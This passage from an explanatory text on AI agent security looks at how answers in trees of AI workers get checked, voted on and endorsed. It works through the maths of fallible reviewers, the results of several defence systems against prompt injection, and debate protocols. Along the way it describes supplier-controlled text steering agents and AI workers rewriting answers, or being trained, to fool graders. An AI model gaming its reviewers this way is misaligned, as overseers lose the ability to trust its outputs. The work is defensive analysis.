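If worker A's documents include both the supplier's website and the company's payment records, the company can remove the website and ask A again. A's new answer is the account on file, which needs no endorsement. If the supplier is new, the company has no payment records for it, so removing the website leaves A with nothing to answer from.

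### When there is nothing to compare with

Many subquestions have no independent expectation to check the answer against. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often the seller's description is the only information on whether a laptop meets it, and the seller could be lying.

For other questions, the parent could get an expected answer only by having someone answer the question again. For example, the root could check worker E's estimate of the fair price of the supplier's work against worker D's estimate of 41,500 euros. Honest estimates rarely match exactly, so the root accepts anything within 5% of D's. A supplier who controls what E reads can push E's estimate as high as 43,575 euros without failing the check. A narrower range would leave less room for manipulation but reject more honest estimates. The check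 also requires a second full estimate, and if the root trusts D's figure enough to check E's against it, it could have used D's figure alone.

The comparison is even harder when the answer is a paragraph. If the root question is about the main risks in a contract, two good answers may word and order them differently. Fixed code can't check whether they agree, so a person or a model would have to read both, including the one an attacker may have written.

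## Certification by a model's judgement or by votes

Suppose the company is considering a two-year contract with the supplier and asks worker F whether to sign. F reads the supplier's website, some customer reviews and a few news articles, then writes a paragraph in favour. The company has no record of the right answer to compare this with, and fixed code can't test a paragraph. The company can instead have a reviewer, usually another language model, read the recommendation and accept or reject it. It can also ask several workers the same question and use the most common answer.

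### An answer that argues for itself

When code compares account numbers, someone who edits the website can only block the endorsement, by causing a mismatch. When a reviewer decides, that person can also cause the endorsement, because the text under review can include reasons to accept it. If the supplier advertises a clean audit on its website, F may repeat the claim, and the reviewer may accept the recommendation because of it. The supplier has then influenced whether the company endorses F's answer, so the endorsement isn't robust.

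The problem with using a reviewer is which values can pass, since the checked endorsement of Askarov and Myers also lets a test read the value it is about to endorse. The set E of acceptable answers becomes every text that the reviewer would accept. A reviewer accepts some wrong answers because they are well written, and an attacker who controls F's answer only needs to find one of them. Multiplication never accepts wrong factors of a large number, even though the set of correct ones is also impractical to list. Restricting F to "sign" or "don't sign" would remove any argument from its answer, but it would also leave the reviewer with nothing to judge.

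### Judgment integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, defined the property that such a reviewer would need. They argue that a secure agent must satisfy four conditions. Three of them concern its actions: it follows only the user's instructions, it doesn't send data where the data shouldn't go, and its third-party tools do only what they declare. The fourth, judgment integrity, concerns its conclusions:

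J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted material the agent has to read, and J is the agent's decision, such as a score or a ranking. The symbol δ stands for anything an attacker adds to the material that is irrelevant to the task, meaning it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. The equation must hold for every such addition.

Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. Someone adds a sentence to a paper claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent gives the paper a better review. The agent hasn't mistaken the sentence for an instruction, so a filter that looks for planted instructions could easily miss it.

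Noninterference would require the same review whatever the paper contained, which would make reviewing pointless. Judgment integrity lets the paper's evidence affect the decision, but nothing else in the paper. This is much harder to enforce, because the reviewer has to read the evidence and everything else together. CaMeL can stop untrusted text from affecting which tools are chosen, but a review has to depend on the text of the paper. Qu and colleagues assessed 11 defences for agents and found that none guaranteed judgment integrity. Five offered partial protection, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text, and six, including CaMeL, offered none.

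The condition is about steering rather than accuracy, so a reviewer that rejects every paper satisfies it.

Lies are a harder case. Suppose the supplier invented the clean audit. One could call the lie irrelevant, because it doesn't change the supplier's real finances, and require the reviewer to ignore it, but the reviewer can't do that without knowing the audit is false. One could instead call the lie relevant, because a correct reasoner who had only this text would count the audit in the supplier's favour. A reviewer could then believe the lie without violating the condition.

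### What a fallible reviewer buys

A reviewer that makes mistakes can still be worth having. Suppose that 90% of the workers' answers are right, and that the reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 |

Wrong answers make up 30 of the 885 accepted, or 3.4%, compared with 10% before the review. But the company also loses 45 right answers, which are 39% of everything the reviewer rejects.

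The general rule is easiest to write in odds. If the reviewer accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, then

odds of a right answer after review = odds before review × a/b

The odds that an answer is right start at 9 to 1, and 9 × 0.95/0.30 = 28.5, so the company accepts 28.5 right answers for every wrong one. The same reviewer leaves far more errors on harder questions. If only half the answers are right to begin with, 24% of the accepted ones are still wrong.

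In the first example, the formula shows that rejecting more wrong answers helps more than accepting more right ones. If the reviewer accepted every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall only from 3.4% to 3.2%. If it instead accepted only 10% of the wrong answers, that share would fall to 1.2%.

### When the worker writes for the reviewer

So far b has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the wrong answers look like. Honest mistakes don't depend on the reviewer, but a worker trying to get its answer accepted will produce mistakes that the reviewer tends to miss.

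Suppose a worker with a wrong answer may rewrite it after each rejection, and each version has an independent 30% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. If right answers get only one attempt, the results are:

| Versions allowed | Wrong answers that eventually pass | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 7.1% |
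| 5 | 83.2% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 10.2% |

With ten versions, the reviewer lets through a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so the company would do better without it. This table may be too pessimistic, because real versions of an answer aren't independent, and a reviewer that notices a flaw once may well notice it again. But a worker that learns from each rejection could get wrong answers through more often than it would by chance.

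Training can have the same effect before the worker submits anything. If a developer rewards a model for answers that an AI grader accepts, the model may learn what graders accept, and its first draft of an answer may then pass as easily as another model's tenth. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks something like this has happened to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one person's impression, not a measurement.

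A company can limit the damage by sending rejected answers to a person instead of back to the worker. It should also have an expert recheck a random sample of accepted answers, because a value of b measured on honest mistakes won't be accurate once workers have adapted to the reviewer.

### Judging an argument in steps

Ought tried dividing the reviewer's job as well as the worker's. Its January 2020 technical report, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, describes experiments in factored evaluation, in which people judge a structured argument through small separate tasks. The arguments supported claims about movie reviews. In 2019, Ought had described the wider problem as how to delegate open-ended questions to experts.

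For F's recommendation, one reviewer might check whether the news articles support a claim about late deliveries, and another whether late deliveries would matter under the contract. Neither reads the whole persuasive paragraph. These checks might catch a false step, but they are less likely to catch something F left out, since every step in an argument can be sound while the argument omits a fact that would have changed the decision.

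### How well models judge research proposals

To use the odds formula, the company needs to know how often its reviewer is right, which is hard to measure without an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead uses the preferences of experienced researchers to test whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

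The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. None of the others did measurably better than chance on this small sample, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would reach 77%, based on comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

These figures fit the odds formula only loosely, because choosing between two proposals is different from accepting or rejecting one. As a rough guide, a reviewer that accepted 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would reduce the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to 6.9%, but would reject four out of every ten right answers.

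Some of the models' mistakes violate the spirit of judgment integrity even without an attacker. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the scoring guide told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

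Human judgement was unreliable too. Before discussion, and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time. Counting only strongly confident judgements after discussion raised this to 68%, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. On a typical open-ended question, a company might not find any reviewer, human or model, that does clearly better than chance.

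A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. By the reader's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable because Fable 5 scored only 48% at low effort and might have improved further with more resources. The other models improved less consistently with extra effort.

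Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, SoundnessBench, which tests how well models judge whether a research proposal's methods are sound before anyone has carried it out. Its 1,099 real proposals are labelled based on their reviewers' views. The 12 models tested tended to be too optimistic. An optimistic reviewer accepts more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the wrong ones count much more heavily in the odds formula.

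### Models that prefer their own work

In a reasoning tree, the reviewer and the worker are often copies of the same model, so the reviewer may favour an answer because it resembles what the reviewer would have written.

The research group Epoch AI found a bias of this sort while testing models on its own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which came out in November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In October, Epoch had tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models in that round earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate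 Epoch*).

A company that used one of these models as both worker and reviewer might therefore accept F's recommendation over a better one from an employee. Waiting for a stronger model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and sometimes increased it. Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce this bias, but the answer could still contain text that persuades the reviewer to accept it.

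### Reviewers in a team of agents

Reviews can also fail because each reviewer sees only one part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where a missed case is fatal. Their two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal, which would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how far to favour safety.

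In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 points with two less capable models.

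They then added reviews. In some teams each coder had a separate reviewer, in others the coders reviewed each other, and in others the manager reviewed everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to focus on the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Across the models, the share of cases caught rose 26 points above the ordinary team's, although the effect was uneven on two of the five. In the most reliable arrangement, which raised the share by 32 points, there was a lead and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

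Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, and together these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The measurements depend on another model's judgement, but Sonnet had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

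The other tasks gave weaker support. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less clearly. Combining a lead with a document again worked best but only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6. In consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, a model judged that teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

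The invoice tree could have the same problem. One reviewer could approve the account number, another the price and a third the sum, while nobody checks whether the goods arrived. The company could make one agent responsible for the whole decision. But an agent that reads every answer also reads the untrusted ones, so it shouldn't be able to endorse them. Srinivasan and colleagues had no attackers in their teams and tested only Claude models. Their results support making one person or model responsible for the whole decision, but they don't show that the person or model would resist manipulation.

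### Voting on a million moves

A parent can ask the same question several times and compare the replies instead of asking a reviewer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

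MAKER gives each move to a separate worker. The worker receives the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting arrangement. The system keeps asking new workers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

To work out how reliable this is, Meyerson and colleagues assume that there are only two candidates and that each vote is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It contains k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is ((1−p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This holds for every such sequence, so the probability that the right answer wins is

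1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.9 and k is 3, the ratio is (1/9)³ = 1/729, and the right answer wins 99.9% of the time. This takes 3.7 votes on average. Having only two candidates is the worst case, because all the wrong votes then go to the same answer.

Voting lowers accuracy if a worker is wrong more often than right. With p at 0.4 and k at 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. The formula can make even a weak judge look good, because it assumes independent errors, while copies of one model share errors. At the same k, a judge that is right 60% of the time, like Fable 5 on TASTE, would reach 77%, the same as the estimate for human experts.

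MAKER also discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these suggest that a worker's reasoning has gone wrong. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The task required 1,048,575 moves, so the error rate for each move had to be very low. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k set to 3, the system completed every move without a mistake. It settled nearly all of them within a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

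This task was ideal for voting because every move had one right answer in a fixed notation, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so workers only had to carry it out. Worker C's invoice total is similar, but F's recommendation isn't, because two workers would almost never write the same paragraph. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which replies mean the same thing, but that model would have to read the replies, and an attacker's text could influence how it grouped them.

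The workers could instead vote "sign" or "don't sign", which makes the replies easy to count. The supplier could still sway all of them at once if they all read its website. If a criminal has changed the account number on the website, five copies of worker A will return the criminal's number five times. The join of five untrusted labels is untrusted, however large the majority. To protect itself against the supplier, the company would need enough voters who rely on sources the supplier can't edit. If it had those sources, it could leave the website out of the vote.

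## How endorsements add up across the tree

A company can have a good reason for every endorsement it makes and still reach a wrong conclusion. Earlier, a fallible reviewer left a pool of accepted answers of which 96.6% were right. Suppose the root question depends on 100 such answers, every one has to be right, and their errors are independent. The chance that nothing is wrong is

0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.031

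or about 3%. To be 90% sure of the whole, the company would need a reviewer so strict that only about one accepted answer in 950 was wrong.

Errors in a real tree are rarely independent. If a single misreading caused all the mistakes, the 100 answers would be right or wrong together, and the conclusion would be right 96.6% of the time. But comparing the answers with one another would not reveal an error they share. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), groups of large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost none of their errors, while small models stay more independent.

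Workers can also pass errors to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time. In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error if it comes from several neighbours. If workers in a tree can't see each other's answers, they can't spread an error among themselves, but their parent still receives it.

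### What a coordinator catches

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bounds the failure rate of a system of n workers. If each worker is wrong with probability p, and the final step sees only their answers and checks none of them, the system fails with probability at most np. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the bound falls to n(1 − d)p by the same reasoning.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in experiments covering 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Workers in independent teams never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator handed out the work and cross-checked the results. Decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some debate.

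| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens the agents used. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites them beside its theorem about the probability of failure, which is a different quantity. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed more than 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Once they accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict success.

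The results favour a parent that checks its workers' answers over one that combines them without checking. But on average, the coordinator only brought the team back to the level of a single agent, and it took almost four times as many turns. Results also varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, which divides easily, and 50.3% worse at a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last.

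### Fifty attempts at one checker

A checker that passes only 5% of wrong answers seems strict. If it sees 50 independent wrong answers, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Fifty wrong answers are as likely to get one past the checker if they come from 50 workers as if one worker keeps rewriting a rejected answer. Limiting retries at each node is therefore not enough, because three attempts at each of 17 subquestions make 51. To keep the chance of endorsing any of these wrong answers at 5%, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in 1,000.

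Secrets can leak through retries in the same way. CaMeL's untracked retry loop, for example, can reveal one bit per attempt. Garby and colleagues consider a single such bit unremarkable, and most formal guarantees allow it because they don't account for whether a program finishes. The leak becomes harmful when it is repeated. Garby and colleagues' theorem for their own calculus also doesn't account for whether a run finishes, so an untracked loop around a program written in that calculus could reopen the leak.

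*SPA* removes the loop. Its planner writes one complete plan for each query, and the query fails if the verifier rejects that plan. The planner receives no explanation and can't keep adjusting a plan until one passes. The system completed 29.0% of AgentDojo tasks with its label checks on and 53.0% with them off. Most of the difference came from plans that used untrusted data for trusted actions, so these figures don't show how much the ban on retries reduces task completion.

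### A budget for influence

FIDES can record that a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but it doesn't add up the bits across answers. *Trident* describes an agent that does. Its planner never reads untrusted text. Instead, it asks a quarantined model questions, and a program called the reference monitor counts each answer the planner reads against an influence budget.

Suppose the planner asks whether an email contains an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. The monitor counts 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.6 bits, whatever the answers are. The invoice amount comes back in a sealed variable, so it adds no bits. A second budget covers feedback. If the success of a query or tool call could depend on something the planner hasn't seen, the monitor counts one bit for revealing whether it succeeded. CaMeL's retry loop reveals this kind of information without counting it.

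If the influence budget is β bits and the feedback budget is σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

observable traces. A trace is the record of what the planner proposed, what replies it got and which calls ran. The bound holds the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions fixed. *Trident* includes a proof of it in Lean. With both budgets at zero, untrusted data can't change the trace at all.

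The paper also introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on the same untrusted content that carries the attack. These are the results under attack with two of the four models, where a user approves every request the system makes:

| System | Completed, GPT-4.1 | Completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeeding, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
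| no defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

No attack on Trident succeeded when the simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. A real user would fall between these two extremes.

The protection in these results came from the sealed variables, the policies and the user, because the experimenters set the budgets too high to run out. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and even a 19-bit budget allows 524,288 traces. The paper estimates the effect of tighter budgets by replaying the recorded runs with a cap of 32 bits on each. With GPT-4.1, successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1% and completed tasks from 54.2% to 49.0%. With the other models, successful attacks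 fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and completed tasks fell by 8 to 15 points. A planner with access to its remaining budget might have chosen different questions as the budget ran low.

All the nodes in a reasoning tree have to share one budget. If 100 parents each had their own 32 bits, an attacker could have 3,200 bits of influence over the tree. *Trident* tests a shared budget with a coordinator and several specialist agents. With every request approved, attacks succeeded in 1.1% of 90 attacked runs, compared with 36.7% for the same team without a defence.

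Like bits, payments add up across calls. Suppose the company lets the assistant pay untrusted amounts of up to 5,000 euros to suppliers on file. Each payment is within the limit, but ten are enough to pay out the full 48,200 euros, and a budget in bits wouldn't catch this. To prevent it, Trident's policies can count earlier calls, and its payment rule can expire after one use.

### Using an old endorsement again

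Suppose the company checks a supplier's account number in March and stores it. In June, the assistant finds the number in its memory, but not the reasons for trusting it. Three of the systems treat such a stored value differently:

| System | Untrusted value stored earlier | Trusted value stored earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Trident | untrusted | untrusted again |
| SPA | untrusted | still trusted |
| PerMIT | untrusted until the user confirms it | a confirmed value stays usable with the same tool |

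Trident's rule is the safest. When a new task starts, it treats everything that the agent wrote in earlier tasks as untrusted, so an attack that succeeded in March can't return in June as trusted data. But the company has to repeat its check, unless an employee enters the number in supplier records that the agent can't change.

*SPA* preserves the original labels and shows the planner only a description of each stored result. On a version of AgentDojo with several queries in a row, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. The label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%.

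*PerMIT* stores the most detailed labels of the three. They distinguish what the user typed, what the user confirmed, what the agent wrote itself, what enough other users have confirmed, and everything else, which is untrusted. When a user confirms a value, the system makes a copy approved for one named tool and leaves the original untrusted. The agent can use that exact value with that tool again without asking. But the approval doesn't record the task, the purpose, the date, the value's position in the call or the other values passed with it.

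An agent can combine separately approved values into a payment that nobody approved. Suppose the user confirms one supplier's account number for the payment tool, and later confirms 48,200 euros as the amount on another supplier's invoice. The agent can then send 48,200 euros to the first supplier. *PerMIT* acknowledges that an agent may combine approved values this way without a joint review. It suggests having a person or agent review combined memories as a new item, but does not test this.

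PerMIT's main theorem is that the user either typed or endorsed every value that reaches a sensitive tool, and that any endorsement was for that tool. The proof assumes that endorsement is sound, meaning that a user who accepts a value intends to use it with that tool. PerMIT notes that a language model acting as the verifier can violate this assumption. If 3.4% of endorsements were unsound, independently of each other, a memory with 100 endorsed values would have a 97% chance of containing at least one with an unsound endorsement.

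The tests give little information about how often endorsements are sound, because attacks succeeded only 0–10% of the time even when the gate accepted everything. None succeeded when a language model decided what the gate accepted. With three of the agent models, the verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of the harmless requests they checked.

PerMIT can also share endorsements, so that once enough users have confirmed an item, others can use it without checking it. By the paper's calculation, under one set of assumptions about the reviewers, a poisoned item has at most a 0.896% chance per attempt of getting enough confirmations. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Correlated mistakes among the reviewers raise the risk further.

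### A flaw that nobody can find

A better checker could in principle have caught each of the wrong answers so far. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case while studying debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the result. In this case, called the obfuscated arguments problem, everyone can know that an argument contains a false step while nobody can find it.

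*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a false answer can pass a review of its subanswers. A dishonest worker says that a number x is prime, when it is really the product of two enormous primes. As evidence, the worker divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. One of these 1,000 claims is false. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but finding the false claim would mean factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. A reviewer who examines the claims one at a time therefore has no grounds to reject any of them.

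In older forms of recursive debate, the honest opponent has to pick out the false claim and would almost always pick the wrong one. Prover-estimator debate moves this burden to the prover, the system making the argument. The prover divides the problem into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. For example, suppose the flaw is in whichever of 1,000 ranges contains a factor, and neither side can locate it. The estimator gives each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.001, so the prover gains almost nothing.

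The estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims as well as to individual ones, so it can represent that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. Each claim is then 99.9% likely to be true, but the conclusion that x is prime is certainly false. If the claims were independent, with the same individual probabilities, the conclusion would have a 37% chance of being true. Endorsement labels can't represent this difference, so a company that endorsed the claims one by one would accept the false conclusion.

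Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with comparable computing effort, even when the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

This must hold no matter how the errors are correlated. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later found and fixed it.

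A conclusion that needs all 100 of its subanswers has ρ = 100. With ε at 0.034, the bound is 3.4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. An argument based on a majority is less fragile. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. With the same ε, errors could overturn that claim at most 13.6% of the time.

The protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each node. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits trees that split each question into very few parts.

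### Endorsing at every node or only at the root

The company could check each of the 100 answers as it arrives, or only the final conclusion. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong answers or conclusions, and someone corrects every worker's answer that fails. Suppose also that the check at the root accepts 95% of right conclusions. If 3.4% of the workers' answers are wrong to begin with and errors are independent, the results are:

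| Where the company checks | Accepted conclusions that are right |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 3% |
| only at the root | 24% |
| every worker's answer | 71% |
| every worker's answer and the root | 96% |

Checking only at the root does badly because almost every conclusion that reaches it is wrong. A rejection there also doesn't show which of the 100 answers to fix. The 90% figure is generous, though. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. If checks removed only that share of errors, checking every worker's answer would raise the chance of a correct conclusion from 3% to 7%.

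To defend against an attacker, the company should separate checking from endorsing. If every node endorses the answers that pass its check, the root receives only trusted answers, and the payment tool has no basis for blocking a false one. An attacker then needs to get only one answer past one of 100 checks. The nodes can instead test answers and reject bad ones without raising any labels. Trident works somewhat like this, in that paying for an answer lets the planner read it, but the data behind the answer stays untrusted and gains no authority over an action.

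The company can't always wait until the root to endorse subanswers. In the invoice tree, nonmalleable information flow requires it to endorse the amount and the account number before either mixes with secrets. It should limit both endorsements to this one payment. The root still needs to check that the account, the amount and the order all belong to the same supplier, because no worker saw all three.
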